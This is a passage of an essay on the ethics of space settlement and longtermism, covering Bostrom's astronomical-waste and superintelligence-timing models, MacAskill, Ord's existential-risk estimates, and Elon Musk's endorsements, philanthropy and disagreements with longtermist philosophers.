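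On Earth, governments can break this cycle by enforcing the peace. Torres doubts that any government could do so between stars. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to get back. Threats of retaliation would also fail if nobody could tell which of many societies had attacked, or if the first strike left no one to retaliate.

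In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), John Danaher discusses Torres's paper and explains that Torres prefers a *maximin* rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Torres concludes that every second of delay in settling space is "immensely desirable".

Danaher thinks that isolation makes war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. He asks why he should care what his neighbours 200 light years away are doing. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) adds that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage over an invading fleet, and that anyone who wanted resources could take them from billions of undefended stars. He also responds to Torres's talk of destroying galaxies. If this means scattering the galaxy's stars, he calculates that the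 weapon would need at least the energy released by converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns, and that the destruction would take tens of millions of years.

Gottlieb's best point is that Torres's argument is weakest for the settlements people might build soon. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on historical empires, that a government can hold together if messages take up to three months and armies up to six. Mars is within those limits, but the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, isn't. The objection therefore does little to weaken the case for a city on Mars, though it counts more against SpaceX's ambition to take consciousness "to the stars".

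Musk accepts part of Torres's prediction. He told Fridman that if humans fill the galaxy, "there will be a galactic war at some point". He also suspects that permanent peace might be worse than a little war, because enforcing it would require repression. Ćirković similarly worries that a power strong enough to prevent conflict between different kinds of people would have to suppress their differences.

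Settlement could multiply suffering by spreading wild animals as well as through war. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* lists the spread of wild animals among the dangers that would remain even if humans kept control of the future. Ćirković replies that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth if humans die out. That is true, but it doesn't excuse creating billions more of them on other planets.

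Gottlieb gives a better answer, which is that much suffering is a by-product of people getting what they want cheaply. Farmers keep chickens in terrible conditions because it is cheaper, not because they enjoy it. Raising livestock in a space colony would be impractical, so settlers would have a strong incentive to grow meat without animals, and people on Earth could use the same technology. This is a reason to hope that the balance of happiness over suffering will improve, though Gottlieb grants that it does not prove the future will be good overall.

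### Surviving and flourishing

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* compares lowering the risk of extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. Lowering that risk makes a future more likely without making it a good one. William MacAskill reaches a related conclusion from a more hopeful starting point in *Better Futures*, essays that the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025. He thinks humanity will probably survive this century but may then achieve only a small part of what it could.

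In one of the essays, MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as a product:

V = S × F

S (surviving) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F (flourishing) is the expected value of the future if we avoid one. If S is 0.9 and F is 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the best future we could realistically reach, the expected value of the future is their product, 0.09. Removing every remaining threat to survival would raise that to 0.10, while doubling F would raise it to 0.18. These numbers are illustrative, but MacAskill cites estimates of 1 to 16 percent for the risk of extinction this century, which leaves much less room to improve survival than to improve what comes after it.

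*Introducing Better Futures* acknowledges that flourishing is probably harder to influence than survival, although the problem is larger and fewer people work on it. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that work on the two is of comparable priority.

The best reply in favor of survival is that extinction is permanent, whereas people who survive into a mediocre future can still improve it. Musk's emphasis on curiosity strengthens this reply, since later generations may understand what matters better than we do. But they must also be free to act on what they learn. If the first settlers' laws or values became impossible to change, surviving would only preserve their mistakes. A self-sustaining city on Mars could raise S by outlasting a disaster on Earth, but how much good that did would depend on how its people treated each other and any other minds they brought or created.

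## The astronomical waste argument: speed against safety

On the total view, every year that the energy of distant stars goes unused is a loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses for each second it delays settling space. He concluded that whether humanity settles space at all matters far more than how soon it does. Musk has reposted the paper.

In 2026 Bostrom published another paper on speed and safety, about when to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work). Counting only people alive today, he mostly favoured moving quickly. Both papers weigh delay against risk in much the same way, but they reach different answers because the earlier one counts a future of billions of years rather than the remaining lifetimes of today's population.

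### Counting the lost lives

Bostrom supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has ten trillion (10¹³) stars. He assumes that each star could support ten billion people with biological bodies, somewhat more than now live on Earth.

His larger estimate is for simulated minds, which would run as programs on computers. He borrows estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷. Dividing the first by the second gives 10²⁵ minds per star. He thinks simulating their surroundings would take little extra computing.

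If each person lives for about a century, a century's delay means losing one whole generation. Dividing the size of that generation by the about 3.2 billion seconds in a century gives the loss per second.

| | Biological people | Simulated minds |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| People in the supercluster at one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
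| Lives lost per second, by division | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Lives lost per second, in Bostrom's words | "over 10¹³" | "about 10²⁹" |

The arithmetic is sound, apart from some generous rounding in the last figure, but the inputs are much less certain. Nobody has built a star-powered computer or simulated a person, and if simulated minds had no experiences, the figures in the right-hand column would not count. That would still leave thirty trillion biological lives per second. Bostrom also mentions Milan Ćirković's estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but he doesn't rely on it because it assumes that future people could use all the energy now going to waste.

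These numbers measure a loss only if the missing lives would be worth living and a life counts for as much in a distant century as in this one. Bostrom addresses utilitarians, who judge actions by the well-being they produce, but he thinks many other people should agree. Someone who cares about friendship, character or beauty gets a similar result if they add up these goods across everyone who enjoys them.

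### Why he chooses safety

Bostrom points out that an existential catastrophe could stop humanity from ever settling space. We could then lose the whole future, rather than the small part of it that a delay would take away. He still thinks delay matters, because bringing settlement forward by one second would create more lives than almost any charity could hope to save. Halfway through the paper, before he turns to catastrophe, he seems to be arguing for haste.

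Suppose that the usable future lasts T years, that each year is worth the same, and that it ends on a fixed date. A delay of D years then loses D/T of the total. If humanity's chance of reaching that future is p, and the delay raises the chance by Δ, waiting is worthwhile when

(p + Δ)(T − D) > pT

When p is close to 1 and the delay is short compared with T, this simplifies to Δ > D/T. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by more than the fraction of the future it uses up.

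If T is a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom writes "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's initial chance of survival were 80 percent, the same cut would be worth about 12 million years, because it would be a larger proportional improvement. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian can replace "maximise expected well-being" with "minimise existential risk".

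The number of lives per star cancels out of the formula because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction. The trade-off between speed and safety is therefore the same whether a star supports ten billion people or 10²⁵. The huge numbers matter only when someone compares the far future with something else, such as treating malaria today.

Other civilisations would change the result only modestly. If they would recover 84 percent of what was lost when humanity died out, as Riché estimated, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about 1.6 million years.

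### What a year of delay costs

During any delay, stars burn out and the accelerating expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something leaving today at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies. Each year of delay puts about three of them out of reach.

Three galaxies contain hundreds of billions of stars but are a tiny share of the total. Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion per year.

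| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

At this rate, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 50 million years. Ord adds that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or improved what people did in each galaxy by the same proportion. His figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The limits might be different without that acceleration.

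Speeding up progress by a useful amount is also hard. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, suggests that moving all of civilisation forward by one year might take about an extra year's work from everyone alive. If humanity had a million years ahead of it, that one-year advance would be worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future, which seems much easier to achieve. Speed could matter more than safety only under unusual conditions, for example if humanity's last years were far better than its average year.

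All these calculations assume that humanity's end has a fixed date. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers what happens if progress brings the end closer, perhaps because people eventually invent something that destroys them. If everything happened a year earlier, people would reach the good times sooner, but humanity would also die out a year earlier. On that assumption, delay does no harm, and speeding up all progress equally makes the future slightly worse. The essay takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely.

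### How the numbers come to favour haste

The simulated-mind estimate implies that each year of delay loses 10³⁶ lives. Someone who considers only this number will find almost any precaution indefensible. A safety rule that delayed a rocket or an AI system by a year would seem to do more harm than all the wars in history combined.

They have left out the size of everything else at stake. Over a billion years, the same estimate gives 10⁴⁵ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore save 10⁴² lives in expectation, a million times as many as would be lost through the year's delay. The rule would be justified if it cut the risk by more than one in a billion. Ord (2020) warns of the same temptation in *The precipice*. He argues that what matters is the proportion of galaxies lost, even though losing whole galaxies might seem to call for "a grand strategy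 of haste".

Bostrom coined the phrase *astronomical waste* for the loss caused by delay, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, writers often use it for the loss if humanity dies out or its expansion goes wrong. A reader who confuses the two meanings could take a warning about extinction as a reason to speed up.

A better argument for speed is that waiting can itself be dangerous. If each year before settlement carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk is 100,000 times the loss from the year's wasted starlight, assuming that settling space would end the risk. Musk's worry about a closing window is an argument of this kind.

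Bostrom's reasoning therefore supports a city on Mars mainly as protection. If humanity's future lasts a billion years, starting to expand ten years earlier would gain about one part in a hundred million of it. If the city raised humanity's chance of survival by even one in a million, that would be worth a hundred times more. But a project that improved survival by more for the same money would be better still, even if it left people on Earth for another thousand years.

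### Counting only people now alive

The 2003 paper also considers the person-affecting view, which Bostrom takes to count only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If none of them would live to see space settled, about six billion people would each lose some 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom considers this loss comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

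Then he considered that some of them might live long enough to benefit, because technology could stop ageing. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1 percent. These people would have to reach the good future before they die of old age, so somebody who cares about them has a strong reason to want speed as well as safety.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this idea in detail. He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, and prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation considered by a heart patient who will die fairly soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

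His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and half of all people are younger than about 30. With it, he supposes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

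(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that ageing would be cured. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if those lives were also twice as good.

### When to launch

In practice people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a rate r, while people go on dying at their present rate, m₀ = 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the death rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400. The delay that gives the highest life expectancy is

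t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives the following delays, where the column headings are the proportion of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

| Risk if launched now | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
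| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

The longest delays are justified when the danger is extreme and safety progress is slow but still useful. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and hardly worthwhile if it is very slow.

In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths that year. If the work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent. If it removes only 1 percent a year, waiting stops being worthwhile at 69 percent.

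These results follow from the same trade-off as in 2003, with a much shorter T. Waiting a year now loses about one fortieth of what is at stake, because about one in forty of the people who could have benefited will die that year. When the overall risk is low, a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies about five months of delay, compared with ten million years on the total view.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people care less about distant years, they should usually wait longer, though the effect reverses when life after the launch would be much better than life now. Caring less about each additional year of a very long life also favours caution. Giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

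He also separates the period before anyone can build such an AI from the period between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests are available, he recommends launching when the results are good and waiting when they are bad, rather than choosing a date in advance.

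Bostrom leaves out the interests of future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, including digital minds that might matter morally. He warns that nobody can simply choose a launch date, and lists ways a pause might go wrong, such as moving research to secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban. He therefore writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

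### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but he was alarmed by Bostrom's paper. He calls Bostrom's statement that he is considering only existing people a "deniability clause". In Häggström's view, it would let Bostrom disown the reckless advice that readers take from the paper, while he postpones, perhaps indefinitely, the analysis that includes future generations.

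The change in Bostrom's position is smaller than this suggests. In 2003 he already said that people with a person-affecting view should balance speed against safety, and in 2026 he cites that paper as showing that very long delays can be best when future generations count. But Häggström is right that a reader could easily miss how much depends on whether future generations count, since the slogan about harbours omits that it applies only to people now alive.

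Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being and ignores what they want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

In online discussion of the paper, other critics argued that existing people care whether humanity continues after they die, so even an analysis of their interests should count that concern. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better theory and is worth examining separately, as philosophers often do. He added that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on the distant future, so his assumption is closer to normal politics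 than concern for all possible future people would be.

His answer is a good defence of writing the paper, but even moderate concern for later generations changes the results. One critic adjusted the basic model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, this adjustment lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

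Critics also asked why Bostrom gave so little attention to other ways of saving people now alive, such as anti-ageing medicine or preserving the brains of the dead for later revival. He agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer. But he noted that anti-ageing research has been slow, and that hardly anyone chooses to have their brain preserved even though current methods may already work.

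Another objection is that the simple model ignores who gets the extra years. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can represent the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Then the simple model would justify a launch that killed 96 percent of people and let the other 4 percent live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a rise in average life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch.

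### How long does a difference last?

The 2003 argument gives safety enormous importance because it assumes that avoiding a catastrophe now makes a difference for a billion years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether we can expect our influence to last that long. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and he can find hardly any examples of people who correctly predicted what effects their actions would have centuries later.

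Preventing extinction is a promising case because extinction is permanent, but survival may not last. People might prevent an engineered plague this century, only for a war to kill everyone in the next and cancel most of what they had achieved. Tarsney calls such events "exogenous nullifying events". According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he examines how much they matter by comparing two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, while research on preventing pandemics would slightly reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe.

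If such an event has a constant probability r each year, a difference made today lasts 1/r years on average. If r is one in a thousand, that is a thousand years, a millionth of the billion-year future. Tarsney considers one model in which humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, and another in which it spreads through space and the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. In the second model, the expected value is proportional to 1/r⁴, so making later disasters ten times less likely makes survival ten thousand times more valuable.

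Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds up well for someone who simply maximises expected value, even though he chose many of his assumptions to be unfavourable to it. But he also finds that, on some plausible views of the world, most of that expected value comes from very small probabilities of enormous payoffs.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a related problem for people who think that humanity is in great danger. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, and that each century is worth the same amount, v. The expected value of the future is then

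v(1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4v

or four centuries' worth. Removing all of this century's risk would raise it to five. The gain is a single century, and it would be the same if the constant risk were 2 percent or 50 percent. On these assumptions, one percentage point of safety this century is worth about five years of civilisation. People who believe that the danger is great usually take this as a reason to think that reducing it has astronomical value, but if the danger stays great, that value is quite ordinary.

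Longtermists reply that we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent it, and that the risk will later fall. Space settlement is one reason to expect this. Ord points out that independent settlements on many worlds would make civilisation much more robust to disasters. Economists have also modelled how faster growth might shorten the dangerous period by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety.

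For humanity to expect another million centuries, the risk would have to fall to about one in a million per century and stay there. Many separate settlements might reduce the risk from asteroids and plagues that far, but not the risk from a hostile superintelligence, so the reply holds only if there is also some reason to think humanity will permanently solve that problem. A single city on Mars would not provide the many settlements or solve the problem of superintelligence.

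### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Multiplying a tiny probability by 10⁴⁵ lives can make almost anything look worthwhile. A project with one chance in 10³⁵ of saving those lives would save ten billion in expectation, more than everyone now alive. Philosophers call this reasoning fanaticism. Someone who followed it consistently could abandon people in need to pursue a scheme that was almost certain to fail.

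Häggström recalls a milder claim of this kind from 2013, when Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström was already uneasy in 2016 about politicians taking such calculations literally.

The usual reply is that the main risks are not tiny. The estimates of extinction risk this century that MacAskill cites, from 1 to 16 percent, would justify a large effort even if only the next few generations counted. The reply works well for governments, which might reduce a risk noticeably, but less well for a single donor whose money lowers the risk by perhaps one part in a billion. However, many ordinary actions, such as voting, also have a very small chance of making a large difference.

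Anyone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities can still prefer safety to speed. The cases for settling space quickly and for settling it safely both rely on a vast future, so both lose their force if that future is too unlikely to count. Even if humanity could expect only another thousand years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a ten-year delay.

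## How far Musk agrees with longtermist philosophers

Musk does not call himself a longtermist, but he has recommended a book and a paper by Bostrom and a book by MacAskill, and he has funded AI safety research. Both admirers and critics therefore often treat him as one. He agrees with the philosophers that the distant future matters and that AI may be the greatest danger to it. He disagrees with most of them about Mars, and his conduct suggests a wider disagreement about what rich people owe to the poor today.

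### The endorsements and the gift

In early August 2014, Musk tweeted that Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* was "worth reading" and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, announced that he would donate $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted the announcement, in which Musk noted that leading AI researchers thought safety was important and said, "I agree with them".

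CSER (2015) expected most of the money to fund technical work and the rest to fund work in economics, law, ethics and policy. CSER is a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, and it had Musk as an adviser. Fortune (2015) reported that by July, 37 research groups had shared $7 million in grants from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. One grant, of £1 million, went jointly to the Cambridge centre and Bostrom's institute at Oxford (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

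Musk's 2015 gift for AI safety is better evidence of his views than a tweet, because it cost him money and few business leaders were funding such work then. But it doesn't show that he was thinking about the distant future. An AI that killed everyone would kill people alive today, so someone who cared only about them would also have had reason to give the money.

In May 2022, Musk reposted a link to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". The post he shared called it "likely the most important paper ever written", words that people often wrongly attribute to Musk. The repost shows that he wanted his followers to see the paper, but not whether he was more impressed by the enormous loss caused by delay or by Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters more than speed.

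Musk's clearest endorsement came on 2 August 2022, when he shared MacAskill's announcement of *What We Owe the Future* and wrote, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy" (Musk, 2022). In the announcement, MacAskill called improving the long-run future "a key moral priority", not the top one, so someone could agree with it and still want to spend just as much on malaria. The book was not yet on sale, so Musk may have read an advance copy or only a description. His comment is good evidence that he recognised ideas like his own, but not that he accepted the book's arguments about particular risks or its limits on what people may do for the sake of the future.

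Musk and MacAskill are close on some points. *Effective altruism's most controversial idea* (Samuel, 2022) quotes a passage in which MacAskill fears that the "brief and slender flame of consciousness" could go out forever. *The colonialism of William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future*, written by a critic, quotes a line in which he says he thinks there is "a moral case for space settlement". Musk had been talking about the light of consciousness since at least 2014, so he did not get the image from *What We Owe the Future*.

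### The messages about Twitter

MacAskill helped found *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how people can do the most good with their money or careers. Longtermism developed within it. MacAskill and Musk met in 2015 at an effective altruism conference, where Musk spoke on a panel about AI, according to The New York Times' *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk’s Number*. They got to know each other better through Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player who briefly advised Musk on philanthropy.

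In March 2022, MacAskill texted Musk on behalf of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded longtermist causes and was interested in buying Twitter. The messages became public that September, during Twitter's lawsuit to make Musk complete his purchase of the company. *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022) reports that Musk first asked, "Does he have huge amounts of money?" MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried was worth about $24 billion. He said Bankman-Fried could easily contribute $1 billion to $3 billion, possibly as much as $8 billion, or up to $15 billion with outside financing, and Musk answered, "That's a start."

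Musk then asked whether MacAskill could vouch for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill said yes, and added that both billionaires cared about "making the long-term future of humanity go well". He evidently thought this would appeal to Musk, but in the messages Bove quotes, Musk asked only about Bankman-Fried and his money. A month later, Musk was still asking a banker whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion available.

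The deal never happened. Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried backed off after the two spoke by phone, although the messages had suggested that Musk dismissed the offer. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In a discussion titled *Will MacAskill’s role in connecting SBF to Elon Musk*, members of the movement criticised MacAskill for vouching for Bankman-Fried and for getting involved in such a large deal without consulting others.

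### How longtermists responded

MacAskill answered Musk's endorsement with a long thread about where they agreed and the many places where they did not. The New York Times reported that one disagreement was about settling space in the near term. A month later, MacAskill told Samuel more bluntly that he worried people would hear about longtermism and think, "That's the Elon Musk worldview", to which he answered "no, no, no". He said it terrified him that powerful people might take his ideas much further than he intended.

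Samuel thought that the book mostly defends a weak longtermism, which gives the future more weight than it gets now. MacAskill told her that he was sympathetic to the strong version and thought it probably right. That makes it harder for him to treat disregard for the present as a misreading of longtermism. In a 2019 paper, he and Hilary Greaves wrote that people judging an action could often "simply ignore" its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. MacAskill told Samuel that they removed the passage in 2021 because they feared it would mislead the public. She replied that the passage fairly stated what the argument implies.

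But he does recognise limits. He told Samuel that taking big risks in pursuit of a utopia would be a mistake, and he writes in the book that the ends do not always justify the means. On its last page he admits that he doesn't know how much people today should sacrifice for future generations.

In 2025, the philosophers were still distancing themselves from Musk. Bostrom wrote in an email to a reporter that Musk was "not a follower of any one particular school of thought" and preferred to reach his own conclusions, according to Deccan Herald. MacAskill, in another email, wrote that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures". He thought the best way to protect the future was to maintain international cooperation, and he objected to dismantling the institutions that make it possible. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute,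 was much more supportive. He said people could quibble about Musk's methods and politics, but that Musk "makes money now and spends it on making the long-term future good".

Effective altruists have disagreed about whether Musk is a longtermist. In an online discussion, *Longtermists are perceived as power-seeking*, one participant thought his career "looks really bizarre" if he isn't one. Another pointed out that people can work to prevent catastrophes without accepting the case for longtermism. In *What do EAs think about the Twitter acquisition*, a member said most effective altruists would not consider him one of them. A later post, *The EA movement needs to be able to disown rogue supporters*, urged the movement's leaders to say so clearly.

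The disagreement over whether Musk is a longtermist is partly about what the word means. Musk could believe that the long-run future is a top priority without belonging to a movement or sharing its politics, just as someone can be a socialist without joining a socialist party. Longtermists also differ among themselves. Asterisk's review of *What We Owe The Future* noted that MacAskill's priorities differed from what most other longtermists were working on. It is more useful to ask what Musk and the philosophers would each do with a billion dollars.

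### Which risks come first

In 2023 Musk called AI far smarter than any human "potentially the most pressing" existential risk, and most longtermists would agree. In 2026, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, lists engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI among its core problems. The problem on its list closest to Musk's project is space governance, which concerns the rules for using and settling space. 80,000 Hours classes this as an "emerging" priority.

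Toby Ord's *The Precipice* helps to explain why a city on Mars ranks so low. Ord gave rough estimates of the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. The table lists some of these estimates, along with a judgement of how much a self-sustaining city on Mars would help in each case.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Protection from a city on Mars |
|---|---|---|
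| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Nearly complete |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Nearly complete |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Good, if the war stayed on Earth |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Partial |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Probably little |

The first three risks add up to 0.11 percent. If the city eliminated all three, humanity would gain no more than from cutting the AI risk by about one ninetieth. These figures are one philosopher's guesses, but the gap is so wide that many of them could be wrong by a factor of ten without making asteroids a better reason for action than AI.

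Ord's main argument is about *correlation*, the tendency of disasters to strike several places together. Suppose that, over a century, each planet has a 1 percent chance of a local disaster that destroys its civilisation, and there is also a 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement. If people live only on Earth, the total risk is 10.9 percent. With a self-sufficient settlement on Mars, the chance that local disasters destroy both civilisations is only 1 in 10,000, but the total risk is still just over 10 percent. A third planet would reduce it by almost nothing.

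Ord thinks that the risks of war, disease and tyranny are somewhat correlated between planets, and that the risk from unaligned AI is almost completely correlated. *Space settlement and the time of perils* doubts the claim about AI, arguing that to reach another world, a hostile AI would need a receiver there as well as a sender on Earth. Martians could refuse to run any software that arrived from Earth after a disaster. But an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably also build rockets, so refusing its messages might only delay it.

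Musk has a better case with engineered pandemics. The trip to Mars takes many months, which would work as a quarantine for most diseases. If a second planet halved the risk from engineered pandemics, the gain would be about fifteen times as large as from removing the first three dangers in the table. But the city would have to be self-sufficient before the pandemic came, and a well-stocked island shelter might give some of the same protection much sooner and at far lower cost.

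Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, made a similar comparison in 2018. He thought space exploration worthwhile, but told Piper (2018), in *The case against Jeff Bezos’s and Elon Musk’s Mars colonies*, that it was slow, expensive and poor protection against many risks, and that he saw other options as "an easier route to success". *Security Among The Stars* is more favourable. It argues that settlement would make humanity safer if settlers kept local disasters from spreading, and that technology invented along the way could reduce dangers on Earth. But it does not consider settlement enough on its own, and warns that making settlements more resilient would also make them less economically viable.

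Timing is another difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that AI powerful enough to transform society will probably arrive before large settlements do, since building them may require that kind of automation. An early Mars base would not yet be a backup, since it would depend on Earth for parts, fuel and people. The planet's soil is toxic, and its surface receives about fifty times as much radiation as Earth's. The guide recommends against hurrying settlement if that makes it even slightly more likely to go badly, for instance because the first arrivals lock in bad rules. The political scientist Daniel Deudney fears that a corporate race into space could end in a form of interplanetary totalitarianism, according to The Conversation's *Effective altruism has caught on with billionaire donors*.

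Musk sometimes uses probabilities, as when he told Senator Ted Cruz in 2025 that killer robots were "20 percent likely" to annihilate humanity. But he has also named several other dangers in ways that make them hard to compare. In 2022 he called population collapse "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". In February 2025 he said the biggest existential danger was someone programming the "woke mind virus" into AI. That spring he told a crowd in Wisconsin that an election for the state's supreme court might affect "the entire destiny of humanity".

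A longtermist would try to estimate how likely each disaster is and how much an extra dollar would reduce the danger. MacAskill told Samuel that he would not endorse longtermism if it rested on tiny chances of vast rewards. Musk usually argues that humanity needs a second planet because the possible loss is so large. He rarely asks whether the same money would buy more safety elsewhere, which is the deciding question for most longtermists.

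Longtermist philosophers also tend to want power over AI spread more widely. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that it would be safer for a group of democracies to build superintelligence together than for any single actor to build it.

### Giving to people alive now

Effective altruists usually start from equal concern, the principle that everyone's pain matters equally, wherever they live. Longtermists extend it to people not yet born. Most people who hold this principle still help people alive today. 80,000 Hours, for example, lists global health as a core problem alongside AI and pandemics.

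Musk speaks more often about humanity, civilisation and consciousness than about individuals who count equally. In early 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that empathy was "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization", adding that empathy was good but "you need to think it through". Effective altruists could agree that empathy needs thought, since they also distrust giving based on sympathy alone. But their reasoning led many of them to buy mosquito nets for people in distant countries, because few other gifts save so many lives for the money.

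In 2021 the director of the United Nations World Food Programme called on Musk and Jeff Bezos to give $6 billion. Musk offered to donate the money if the UN could prove that it would end world hunger. The director replied that it would not end hunger but would save 42 million people from starvation, and the programme published a plan. That is about $143 a person. An effective altruist would also ask for evidence, but a gift doesn't have to end hunger to be an excellent use of money. According to The Conversation, there is no public record that Musk gave anything to the programme. He soon gave his own foundation Tesla shares that *Musk's questionable existential risk rhetoric* values at about $5.7 billion.

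US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their assets a year. The Musk Foundation's tax filing for 2023 showed that it had fallen about $421 million short. A foundation has another year to make up a shortfall. A longtermist might have good reasons to save money for a better opportunity, but Bostrom and MacAskill think the dangerous period may be close, which is a reason to spend on safety soon.

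Musk may not regard the foundation as his main way of doing good. In a 2017 email to a Tesla lawyer, he said he wanted a larger pay package only to put the money toward Mars, which he saw as a way to reduce existential risk. This resembles *earning to give*, or taking a well-paid job to donate the income, which MacAskill recommended to Bankman-Fried in 2012. But MacAskill's version requires the giver to look for the most effective recipient, whereas Musk had already chosen a project that his own company was pursuing.

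Musk has also criticised other people's giving. In June 2026 he said that the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who has given away $26 billion, was "sadly" making the world a worse place (Lake, 2026, *Elon Musk on MacKenzie Scott giving away $26 billion of her fortune*).

### The cuts to foreign aid

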